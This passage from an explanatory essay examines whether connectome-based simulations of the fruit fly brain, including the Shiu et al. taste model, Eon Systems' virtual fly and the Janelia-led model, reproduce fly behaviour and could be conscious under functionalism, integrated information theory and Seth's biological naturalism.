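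To find the neurons responsible, the team next activated each of the model's 200 most responsive neurons in turn to see whether it made MN9 fire, then silenced each one during sugar stimulation to see whether MN9's firing fell by at least a fifth. The matching tests used living flies whose chosen neurons carry a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could switch those neurons on or off. In the largest test, the team activated 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The table compares the main predictions about feeding with the results in flies, some of which come from the team's earlier work.

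| Prediction | Cell types compared | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Known feeding neurons respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Activating known feeding neurons extends the proboscis | 10 | 8 |
| Silencing neurons known to be necessary weakens the response to sugar | 5 | 3 |
| Neurons respond to water | 2 | 2 |
| Silencing a neuron does, or does not, weaken the response to water | 11 | 9 |
| Activating a neuron does, or does not, extend the proboscis (large screen) | 106 | 101 |

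Taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had suggested that they attract flies to it. The model instead predicted that these neurons inhibit MN9. Even strong activation of them did not stop MN9 from firing in response to intense sugar stimulation, whereas activating bitter-sensing neurons did. In living flies, activating either kind of neuron likewise reduced feeding on weak sugar water, but only the bitter-sensing neurons stopped flies from responding to a strong solution.

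Shiu and colleagues used antennal grooming as a second test, with the same settings. A fly brushes its antennae when sensory neurons in them detect movement. When the team activated 147 of these neurons in the model, activity spread to the interneurons and descending neurons that earlier experiments had linked to grooming. Two groups of the sensory neurons connect to an interneuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and calcium recordings in living flies confirmed this.

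By the calculation above, at 100 spikes per second, 78 synapses would normally be more than enough to make aBN1 fire. But the second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference. When the team silenced those three neurons in the model, the second group did activate aBN1. Nobody had yet tried this in a fly, so the explanation is still a prediction.

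### What 91 and 95 per cent accuracy mean

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experimental results and found that 91 per cent agreed. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* instead gives an accuracy of 95 per cent for "motor behavior". This figure probably comes from the large screen, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct. Shiu and colleagues also mention 95 per cent agreement between the standard model and a version with stronger synapses, but that comparison did not involve flies.

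The screen makes the model look better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 neuron types in it moved the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model did better than this. It predicted movement for 11 types, 10 of them correctly, and missed 4 that did move the proboscis. Without the screen, 84 per cent of the model's remaining predictions are correct.

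These figures don't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces, or how closely its activity matches that of a whole brain. Most of the predictions are about whether a neuron responds or has an effect at all, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. For a functionalist, the results are still more relevant than a match with a recording, because many of them concern interventions. The model correctly predicts many results of activating or silencing a particular neuron, which the worm models often failed to do.

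The model's predictions do not depend much on the exact value of W_syn. Raising it by 30 per cent reduced accuracy to 88 per cent, and lowering it by 30 per cent reduced accuracy to 85 per cent, after the team adjusted the stimulation to compensate. The predictions depend more on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team made glutamate excitatory, the bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

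### What the model leaves out

A living brain is always active, and much of the work of its inhibitory neurons is reducing ongoing activity. The model has no resting activity, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Shiu and colleagues think this explains why the model fails to predict that an inhibitory neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis in living flies. Phantom may work by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which would otherwise suppress the feeding circuit. Scapula is silent in the model, so Phantom has no activity to reduce.

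The model also cannot learn, because its weights never change, and it has no hunger, thirst or other internal states. It omits gap junctions and neurons that signal without spikes, and it ignores differences in the neurons' shapes and receptors. About 7 per cent of the neurons in the FlyWire images probably release the neuromodulators dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. The model treats all three as ordinary fast excitation.

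The model also leaves out neuropeptides, and this omission can matter even in the circuit it describes best. Silencing the neuron Usnea weakens feeding in living flies but has little effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, so in Usnea alone they reduced the activity of a gene that flies need to process them. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The worm experiments at Princeton likewise found signals that the wiring diagram did not predict.

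Some of these gaps count more than others against consciousness in the model. A functionalist could regard the missing neuron shapes as harmless if point neurons perform the same computations. The lack of resting activity and internal states is harder to dismiss, because a waking fly is already hungry or alert to some degree when it responds to sugar, while the model responds without being in any waking state.

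### A visual model trained on a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead set the missing quantities in their motion-vision model by training it on films. Eon Systems, the company that Shiu later joined, reports in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that the model covers 64 types of neuron and tens of thousands of individual cells. Shiu and colleagues point out that models trained this way need a clearly defined task and have far more free parameters than their own model does; one has 734.

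Training can find settings nobody has measured, instead of giving every neuron the same ones. But it depends on the modellers being right about what the circuit does. Motion vision has an obvious task, but to train the whole brain, a modeller would have to decide what the parts involved in hunger, courtship and sleep are for, and how much weight to give each. The taste model avoids this problem by making cruder assumptions about every neuron.

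A better fit would not necessarily make the visual model a better candidate for consciousness. People process much visual information without being aware of it, and most theories of consciousness are meant to explain what distinguishes the conscious part. A model can reproduce motion detection accurately and still include only processing that can occur without conscious experience.

### Is a living fly conscious?

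According to *Phenomenal interface theory*, the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness holds that consciousness is a realistic possibility in insects. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review evidence from emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and the distinction between self and other, and conclude that insect consciousness is still not formally certain. Overgaard (2021) writes in *Insect Consciousness* that no available method can test whether insects have experiences.

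Andrew Barron and Colin Klein deny that worms have experiences, but argue in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016) that insects do. Following the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, they hold that the vertebrate midbrain, a region beneath the cortex, combines information from the senses and the body into a representation of the animal moving through space, and that this is enough for basic experience even without a cortex. Insects have brain structures that do the same job. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* singles out the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, which in Barron and Klein's account corresponds to the superior colliculus of the vertebrate midbrain. They argue that if the function is sufficient for experience in vertebrates, it should be sufficient in insects.

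The first premise is the more vulnerable. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* disputes it, citing brain lesions and the widely held view that people need a cortex for experience. Merker relied partly on people born with almost no cortex and on rats whose cortex had been removed, but such cases are hard to interpret because purposeful behaviour may not require experience. Other critics object that an animal can select among stimuli and represent its surroundings without feeling anything, which Barron and Klein accept. Replying to commentators in *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron trace part of the disagreement to different views of what subjective experience is and what the midbrain can do.

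On Barron and Klein's view, the simulated taste experiments lack the activity that would make an insect conscious, even though the model has the wiring for it. The FlyWire map includes the central complex, and Shiu and colleagues mention that a similar integrate-and-fire model reproduced one of the region's known activities, in which a patch of firing moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. But in the taste experiments the simulated fly has no body and never moves, so it has no position or heading to represent.

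### Integrated information in anaesthetised flies

Leung, Cohen and colleagues applied IIT's calculations to recordings from 13 living flies, each both awake and under the anaesthetic isoflurane (*Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, 2021). A thin probe with a line of electrodes provided 15 channels, from the edge of the brain to its centre. Each channel measured a local field potential, the combined electrical activity of many neurons around an electrode.

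The team treated each channel as on when its voltage was above its median and off when it was below. Because the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as channels are added, they analysed four channels at a time, in all 1,365 possible combinations. For each of the 16 joint states of four channels, they used the recording to estimate how likely each channel was to be on 4 milliseconds later. They then calculated capital Phi according to IIT 3.0, the version before the one described earlier. IIT 3.0 defines capital Phi as the information lost when the whole system is divided at its weakest point.

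Capital Phi was lower under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies. The team also calculated a value for each of the 15 subsets of every four-channel system. A classifier trained on these values distinguished waking from anaesthesia within the same fly more accurately than one trained on capital Phi alone, but it was no more accurate on flies that were not in its training data.

The fall in capital Phi occurred all over the brain. The outer channels had slightly more integrated information than the central ones. Leung and colleagues had expected the opposite, because many researchers regard processing at the edges of the fly brain as mostly one-way. A system with only one-way connections has no integrated information, so the team took their results as a sign of feedback throughout the brain.

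That conclusion is less certain than the fall. Leung and colleagues observed the channels without setting their states, so their probabilities measure only how well one channel predicts another. Two channels that pick up the same slow rhythm would predict each other even if neither affected the other. The channels are also not units by IIT's own criteria, and the team did not search all possible systems and grains for a complex. They say their results can neither confirm nor refute IIT, partly because nobody knows whether flies are conscious.

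Statistical complexity, a simpler measure than integrated information, also falls in flies under anaesthesia. It is roughly how much information about its past a process must retain to generate its future. Munoz, Leung and colleagues (2020), in an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, found that it fell under isoflurane even in recordings from a single channel, which by itself carries no information about integration between regions. So integrated information is not the only quantity that follows the state of the fly's brain.

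The same analysis would not work on the model at rest, because the network is silent. It has no changes of state from which to estimate probabilities, and no waking activity for a simulated anaesthetic to suppress. Adding background activity would make the comparison possible, but the result, like the one for the six-node worm, would not apply to the computer running the model.

### Feedback loops and broadcasts in the model

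Many connections in the fly's brain could carry the feedback that recurrent processing theory requires, including those Dorkenwald and colleagues counted from the central brain back to the optic lobes. In the simulated taste and grooming experiments, nearly all the visual connections are inactive because nothing stimulates the eyes and no neuron fires without input. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activates only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons.

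The taste circuit also contains a feedback loop. Usnea receives signals that begin in the sugar-sensing and water-sensing neurons, and it has synapses directly back onto them. The model predicts that Usnea responds to both tastes, so the loop carries signals during a run, although in living flies Usnea responds only to water. But the loop has little chance to change the sensory response, because the program raises the sugar neurons' voltage directly, and each artificial input forces a spike whatever Usnea sends back. In a living fly, feedback could make the sensory neurons more or less sensitive to the next drop of sugar.

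To find out what a loop contributes, a modeller could delete only the connections that lead back to earlier stages and see whether activity there changes. Silencing a whole neuron would not isolate the loop's effect, because it removes the neuron's forward and backward signals together. Deleting only the backward connections would be easy in the model but very difficult in a fly. If activity in the earlier stages did not change, a defender of recurrent processing theory would have reason to deny that the model was conscious of the taste in that run, even though its wiring diagram contains loops.

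The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a study of living flies that suggests grooming is "largely feedforward". In that study, the term means that central circuits issue commands in advance, without constant correction from the senses. The neurons that prepare the commands could still form loops, so the finding does not settle whether grooming involves the feedback that the theory requires.

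Short paths connect almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, so the wiring also seems suited to the broadcast that global workspace theory requires. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that small, largely independent groups of neurons best describe the network's activity. In its simplified mathematical analysis, stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. These results are predictions from the wiring, and the paper calls for experiments that disturb neurons to establish how far signals spread.

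The taste simulations look more like a set of local pathways than a broadcast. When the team stimulated sugar and water neurons strongly enough to produce the same firing in MN9, 377 neurons responded to sugar and 391 to water, and 250 responded to both. Sugar and bitter pathways shared only two neurons. Signals from several tastes compete to control MN9, but a workspace would also have to send the winning signal back out to processes such as memory and navigation.

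In living flies, tasting sugar affects memory, foraging and egg-laying. The model may fail to reproduce this kind of broadcast because it has no resting activity, internal states or proper neuromodulation. A workspace theorist can therefore conclude that the published runs contain no sign of a workspace, but not that the living fly lacks one. Ignition is also untested. The number of active neurons rises with the strength of the stimulus, but a test for ignition would have to check whether it jumps at some point.

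### The same network on Loihi 2

The Sandia engineers, whose results appeared in August 2025, ran the fly network on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The chips spread the neurons over 1,440 small cores, each storing its neurons' states and incoming connections next to the circuits that update them. The cores send each other spikes as short messages. The engineers repeated the sugar experiment with about 20 sensory neurons, and only about 0.3 per cent of the network became active.

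Moving the network required changes to the model. The chips use whole-number arithmetic with limited precision, and the engineers capped connection weights at 255 synapses on the excitatory side and 256 on the inhibitory side. The caps affected 1,091 connections, about 0.007 per cent of the total. The engineers also changed the sugar stimulus so that it adds to g instead of forcing the voltage up. As a result, some neurons fired more than in the original simulation and others less.

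The second change is technically minor but could matter to recurrent processing theory. On the chips, a sugar neuron adds the artificial stimulus to its input from the rest of the network, so feedback from Usnea is more likely to change its response. The engineers compared average firing rates and did not look at individual loops, so it is unknown whether feedback had this effect in these runs.

To test whether their changes explained the differences in firing, the engineers made the same changes to a simulation on an ordinary computer. Its average firing rates then matched those of the chips. For comparing the theories, this adapted simulation is a better counterpart to the Loihi 2 run than the original model is, because it runs practically the same model as the chips on a different machine.

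A computational functionalist who takes the network's equations to describe the relevant computation should judge both machines the same way. If the simplified network lacks something that consciousness requires, neither machine is conscious. Speed makes no difference on this view, although the chips simulated one second of activity in 54 milliseconds and the original software took 4.4 seconds. Kanai and Ma require the machines to respond to interventions in the same way, so matching average rates alone would not be enough. On their account, the chips might even be better candidates for consciousness, since each neuron's state has a fixed place in one core, whereas an ordinary computer moves it between different memories.

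Another of the engineers' tests shows why a functionalist has to look beyond the amount of activity. To measure speed in a busier network, they made every neuron fire at random, at average rates between 0.5 and 40 spikes per second. They also made the connections so weak that one neuron's spikes had almost no effect on whether another fired. This run therefore reproduced much less of the fly's organization than the sugar experiment did, even though a plot of its spikes could look more like a living brain than a plot of the sugar experiment's few hundred active neurons.

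Under IIT, the ordinary computer probably breaks up into many tiny complexes, as the toy computer did. Marshall and colleagues exempt chips like Loihi 2 from this conclusion, but Loihi 2's physical circuits do not copy the fly's wiring. Each core handles about 96 neurons on average, using shared memory and circuitry. If those neurons depend on the same hardware, they may fail IIT's condition on larger units, as the toy computer's registers did.

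The engineers also saved memory by letting incoming connections share an entry when they had the same weight and target. This reduced the largest number of separate inputs to a neuron from 10,356 to 165 without removing any connections. An alternative arrangement needed 20 chips and a limit on the inputs of the most connected neurons. A functionalist has little reason to care how the connections are stored if the neurons still affect one another in the same way. Under IIT, storage is part of the physical structure, so even two arrangements of the same network on the same kind of chip could have different phi, though nobody has calculated it for either.

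## Simulated fly brains connected to simulated bodies

In the taste experiments, activity in the fly model ended at a motor neuron that had no muscle to move. During 2026, several groups connected such models to simulated bodies. With a body, the simulated fly's movements can change what its senses detect, and the new input can then change its next movement. A body also makes a simulation more convincing to watch, even when the simulated neurons have little influence on its behavior. To judge how much of a fly these models contain, one has to check whether each step in this loop comes from measurements of flies, from training, or from rules a programmer wrote.

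### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks through a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and eats a piece of banana. The announcement, part of which Human Progress reprinted, attributes these behaviours to the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics". Futurism quoted co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying that the video was "not an animation". On 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, chief executive Andregg (2026) called the simulation "a real uploaded animal".

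Eon Systems' technical account, published two days later, is much more cautious. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds and begins when something happens to the virtual body. If a leg or the proboscis touches food, the program activates sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. Imaginary dust on the antennae activates touch-sensitive neurons. Experiments on living flies had established what these neurons respond to, but Eon chose by hand how strongly each event activates them.

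The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. It is essentially the model of Shiu and colleagues, with no learning and no hunger. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that only the model's wiring and synapse counts come from the map.

Next the program reads a few descending neurons. A living fly has more than a thousand of these, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. In Eon's simulation, oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and another group starts antennal grooming. Feeding depends on the motor neuron MN9. Earlier research had linked all of these neurons to these behaviours, but Eon picked another number by hand to set how sharply the fly turns at a given firing rate.

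Finally, the command goes to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that a Swiss laboratory built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Controllers trained to imitate real flies move its 87 joints, and a physics simulator calculates the forces and the fly's new position. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique that appeared within weeks of the video. Eon's simulation contains none of them. Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but in making it Eon also concedes that its simulation's equivalent of the engine did not come from the fly's nervous system.

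Viewers of the video could easily misread the brain-shaped cloud of dots that flickers with activity beside the walking fly. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), this activity comes from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, which Eon runs alongside the brain model. Eon feeds the visual activity into the brain model but calls it somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does.

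The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon published the code for the brain model, most of which was already available, but not the code that connects it to the body. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist describes trying to rebuild the missing part on a laptop. After three days, the virtual fly shuffled forwards while its sugar neurons were active, and the hobbyist thought it was choosing to approach food. But the program was also forcing activity in P9, a neuron that triggers forward walking. The hobbyist believes that Eon's simulation does the same, though Eon's account mentions only oDN1 for forward speed. If a program activates a walking neuron from outside, the wiring does not explain why the fly starts walking, though it may still explain where the fly turns or stops.

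Andregg also wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches the share of correct predictions in tests of the model without a body. It does not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour resembles a living fly's, and Eon's technical account includes no such measurement.

### The argument over "upload"

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script would have produced much the same video with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that a body trained to balance and walk can turn even random signals into plausible steps, and so hides the brain model's mistakes.

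The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how a team led by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. An artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The team trained this network with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many adjustments and keeps those that earn a higher score. The virtual body walked like a fly. As with the legged robot steered by a simulated worm, the wiring cannot explain the walking, which here came from the training.

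The sphinx does not refute everything in Eon's demonstration. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon's account mentions imitation learning for the body and hand-chosen rules for the connection. On either account, the brain model contributes little to the gait, and Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suspects that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Feeding is harder for the critics to dismiss. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model, sugar almost never activated MN9, so a shuffled brain attached to the same body would probably walk past the banana. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory proposes testing whether a randomly connected network can produce the same behaviours, but Eon has not published such a control.

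Part of the dispute is over the word "upload". According to the critique, uploading a photograph yields the same photograph, so an uploaded fly should do whatever the original would have done, even in untested situations. Andregg replied in an interview that uploading comes in levels. By that standard, the critique replies, the model of Shiu and colleagues would already have been a partial upload two years earlier, without a body. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the simulation is not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

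The word matters for consciousness because it suggests that whatever the fly experienced has moved into the computer. A functionalist would accept this only if the model reproduced the organization on which the experience depended, and Eon's evidence covers only a few pathways from the senses to a few outputs. The Carboncopies Foundation asks for different evidence: whether the neurons of the fly's internal compass behave as they do in a living fly, whether the model changes with the animal's state, and whether it retains one individual's memories. Eon's model has no hunger or learning, so it cannot change with the animal's state. It also uses the same rule to convert all synapse counts into strengths, so it is unlikely to retain an individual's memories.

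### The male connectome and the games

Some of the gaps in Eon's loop were due to an incomplete map. FlyWire covers only the brain, so Andregg's team could not trace the motor neurons that move the legs. Two newer maps include the nerve cord. The first, of a female fly, appeared in June 2026. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports evidence from this map that many behaviours are controlled by local circuits near the body parts involved, with no single command centre in the brain. If so, a simulation of the brain alone omits some of the circuits that control behaviour, as well as the motor neurons that move the legs.

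*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* in September, presents the male fly connectome. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* gives the number of synaptic connections as 125 million.

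Anyone can download the map, and within days people had connected it to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a project by the developer Alex Wormuth in which each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulates the model's sensory neurons and the resulting activity operates the controls. In another, by Jessica Paquette, the fly model plays *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. A fly has no neurons for operating a game controller, so each developer had to decide how the model's activity would control the game.

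In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reports that he looked for the source code of these projects, and that most of those he could check do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The project in his title, in which a fly model plays a rhythm game, was trained so heavily on one song that it fails on others, so it can hardly be responding to what it sees. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or train the connectome itself with backpropagation, which calculates how to change each number in a network to reduce its errors. Mineault finds this work fun but considers the connectome beside the point, since the training could have solved the task with another network. He does think the nerve cord could transform simulations, because a brain model can now reach the neurons that move the body. But he considers making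 an intact connectome run the whole loop to be a research problem still.

One hobby project comes closer to a full loop and documents each step. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons, using the settings of Shiu and colleagues, that drives a small walking machine. A program calculates how the image from a webcam moves and stimulates the simulated motion-detecting neurons accordingly. It stimulates a different group when something in the image expands, as an approaching object would. The activity of the motor neurons for the left and right legs determines two speeds, one for each side of the machine. The program also passes sensor readings of the machine's rotation and motor speeds to neurons that serve balance and the sense of leg position in a fly.

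According to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, the *Doom* and *Mario* systems lack this last link. Their controls change the next picture, which creates a kind of loop, but it runs entirely through the screen. The walking machine's loop is more like a fly's, but it leaves out most of the fly's motor control. A living leg bends because many muscles contract in sequence, and two speeds cannot represent that.

### A body matched muscle by muscle

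A team led from Janelia presented a more careful attempt in November 2026, at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience in Washington. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how its researchers had already trained an artificial network to copy the walking and flight of real flies, and then let it control a lifelike simulated body. Since a network without a fly's wiring can produce convincing walking, such walking is weak evidence for a connectome model. The new model offers better evidence because its builders also compared its internal activity with recordings.

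The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the team reconstructed the fly's body and its movements from high-resolution images. They then matched each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals. Eon skipped these links, and the hobbyists replaced them with a few rules. The method extends the one used to train the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues. Mason McGill, who explained the new work at the meeting, also contributed to that model.

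When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons produced activity patterns like those in living flies making similar movements. When they activated the same neurons while the virtual fly was walking forward, it turned.

This evidence is stronger if the team trained the model only to move like a fly, because the match between its neural activity and the recordings is then a successful prediction. If recordings of those neurons also helped shape the model, the match is partly built in. Training a version with shuffled wiring in the same way would show how much the connectome contributes, and a written paper would need to report that comparison. The results were presented in a conference talk before peer review, and the model was not yet public. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped build the connectome it uses, called the approach very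 promising and was waiting to try it herself. SciTechDaily names her as a lead author of the June map, so the virtual fly probably has a female's wiring.

| Link in the loop | Eon Systems' fly | *Fly Rig Anatomy* | Janelia-led model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the world to sensory neurons | Measured neuron types, with strengths set by hand | Rules written by hand for camera and motion sensors | Receptors matched to sensory neurons |
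| Wiring | Measured, brain only | Measured, brain and nerve cord | Measured, including the nerve cord |
| Properties of neurons | Mostly one set of values, with one fitted constant | The same set of values | Trained |
| From neurons to movement | A few descending neurons, with rules written by hand | Two speeds calculated by hand-written rules | Motor neurons matched to 96 leg muscles |
| Source of the gait | Controllers trained on real flies | The walking machine's mechanics | The trained network and its simulated muscles |

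### What a body adds for a functionalist

Kanai and Ma's definition requires a machine to have counterparts of the animal's body and surroundings if these belong to the organization that matters for consciousness. Whether they do depends on the theory. Barron and Klein tie an insect's experience to a representation of its moving body. Eon's fly has a position and a heading to represent, unlike the model in the taste experiments. But to satisfy Barron and Klein's theory, the heading would have to be represented in the brain model, for example in the activity of the ring of compass neurons, and not only in the physics engine.

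Critics of Eon asked for this evidence, but Eon's technical account reports none. Visual input has little effect in Eon's loop, and the brain model is inactive without stimulation, so there is no particular reason to expect a working compass. The test would be easy, because the model includes all the relevant neurons and someone with the code could record them during a turn. It would be more informative for the Janelia-led model, because the simulated limbs send back signals about the fly's own movement.

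A loop through the body also differs from the feedback inside the nervous system that recurrent processing theory requires. A thermostat's output changes the temperature it measures next, but nobody considers this perception. Adding a body could make internal feedback more important, for instance because a fly could use it to distinguish its own movement from movement in the world, but the network would still have to contain that feedback.

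### Seth's case for biology

Anil Seth thinks that even a perfect simulated loop between brain and body would lack something essential for consciousness. His 2025 article on conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism argues against the idea that computation is enough for consciousness and discusses why life might matter.

The negative argument starts from the difficulty of separating program from hardware in a brain. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on different hardware, but evolution was under no pressure to keep the two apart. When a neuron fires, it uses energy, alters its own chemistry and may change its structure, all of which affects how it fires later. So there may be no level at which someone could separate the computation from the biology. Seth also observes that an algorithm specifies the order of its steps but not how long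 they take, whereas living processes run in continuous physical time and have to keep going to hold off decay.

The positive argument starts from predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to improve its predictions. On this view, what a person perceives is the brain's best guess about what caused the signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those about heartbeat and blood chemistry, mainly to keep temperature, sugar and oxygen within the range in which the animal survives. Seth proposes that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, and that a basic experience of being a living body underlies them.

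Seth then extends his account of regulation to single cells. A cell uses energy and material from its surroundings to rebuild its own parts, including its outer membrane and the machinery that does the rebuilding. Biologists call this autopoiesis, and a cell that stops doing it falls apart. Seth sees continuity from this self-maintenance to the brain's regulation of the body, and then to feeling. If he is right, experience may depend on metabolism itself and not only on its pattern. He offers this as a reason to doubt computational functionalism, not as proof against it, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things.

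Eon's virtual fly has joints and contact forces but no metabolism. Eating banana replenishes nothing, because the fly has used nothing up. A programmer could add an energy store that falls with every step and end the run when it reaches zero. But electricity from the wall would keep the processor running throughout, and the processor would be in the same condition after the virtual fly starved as before. As with Searle's example of digestion, the program would only calculate the process. A physical robot does not solve the problem either. The walking machine has real legs that can break, but it does not build or repair them.

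A functionalist will ask how metabolism affects experience. If it does so by changing how neurons behave, as when a shortage of sugar makes some cells fire less and releases hormones that act on others, a modeller can include these effects, and a model that leaves them out is incomplete. But if metabolism affects experience without changing how neurons behave, two brains could work identically and produce identical reports while only one had experiences. Chalmers uses this consequence in his replacement argument against anyone who ties consciousness to a particular material.

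The reply shows that a model can include everything metabolism does to the neurons, but not that these effects are all that matters, which is the point in dispute. Seth can also reject the setup of the replacement argument, because an artificial part that matched a neuron's chemical exchanges with its surroundings might have to be a living cell. One objection to his own argument is that bacteria and plants also maintain themselves, and hardly anyone takes this as sufficient evidence that they feel. Metabolism must therefore combine with something else, presumably some organization of the nervous system. Every animal that people are confident is conscious has both, so we cannot tell from the known cases whether metabolism is necessary or only happens to be present.

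Under IIT, adding a simulated body changes nothing important about the computer. The leg positions are more values in memory, which the same processor updates along with the voltages. The chip's wiring is the same, so the reasons for expecting it to break up into tiny complexes still apply. A physical robot adds a real causal loop between its legs and the computer, through its sensors and cables. But that loop is a bottleneck like those in the toy computer, so under IIT the robot and computer would almost certainly not form a single complex.

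### Unease and denial

Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that the game demonstrations subject the virtual fly to torture. Someone might think so because the *Doom* program stimulates two dopamine neurons when the player takes damage, and neurons of this type signal punishment in living flies. But labeling a simulated neuron as a punishment neuron does not make the simulation suffer. A functionalist would require the neuron's activity to have the same effects in the model as in a living fly, such as weakening particular synapses and changing what the animal avoids. Even then, whether the simulation suffers would depend on whether punishment hurts a living fly.

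Mineault writes flatly that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". The engineering reasons he gives are strong evidence that nobody has uploaded a fly. They also remove the best functionalist argument for experience in these demonstrations, because a model whose behavior comes from a trained add-on can't be said to share the fly's organization. But showing that the machine has no experience also requires a theory, such as IIT's account of computer hardware or Seth's account of life. If models like the Janelia-led one succeed, the engineering objections will weaken, but the objections based on IIT and Seth's account will not. Mineault is probably right about the present demonstrations, but he is more certain than his reasons justify.

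The writer Matt Webb similarly thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient, by which he means able to feel, but in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) he reports that seeing the experiments gave him "a nagging feeling of wrongness". He gives two reasons. The map derives from something that was alive, and he believes that the pattern of neurons captures part of what a fly is. The map might also be an ancestor of later software that does feel, an idea he calls highly speculative. Neither reason implies that anybody is harming a fly model now. The lack of respect troubles him because habits formed with a fly may persist when the map comes from a cat or a human baby. He does not want the experiments to stop, and asks only that people begin to practise respect and gratitude in small ways. Someone who shares Mineault's view of the machines could still agree with this.

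Andregg, who has the most reason to want the fly to be an upload, does not claim that it is conscious. He writes that nobody knows what its experience is, that Eon takes seriously the possibility that it has experiences, and that the company is working to give it a rich environment instead of a test box. It would be reasonable to care about the fly's experiences if it had any, but the model that Eon describes has no lasting moods or memories for a rich environment to affect. After the activity from a stimulus dies away, the model's neurons return to the same state, whatever environment the virtual fly has been in.

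## The Blue Brain model of rat cortex

The fly models cover a whole brain but reduce each neuron to a point. The Blue Brain Project instead modelled a small block of rat cortex in which every neuron has branches and ion channels. The block, described in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015), is two millimetres deep and less than half a millimetre across, and represents part of the area that receives touch signals from the hind leg. It has no body and produces no behaviour, so the team could only compare it with tissue. It is also stranger to ask whether the block could be conscious than to ask the same about a fly, because few people have a view on whether a piece of cortex feels anything.

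### Building a block of cortex from samples

Nobody had mapped the wiring of rat cortex, so the team measured samples and used algorithms to fill in the rest. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices from two-week-old male rats and stained them to make their branches visible. Experts could classify 2,052 of these neurons by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of them in three dimensions and distinguished 55 shapes. A program then made variants by slightly changing the angles and lengths of the branches.

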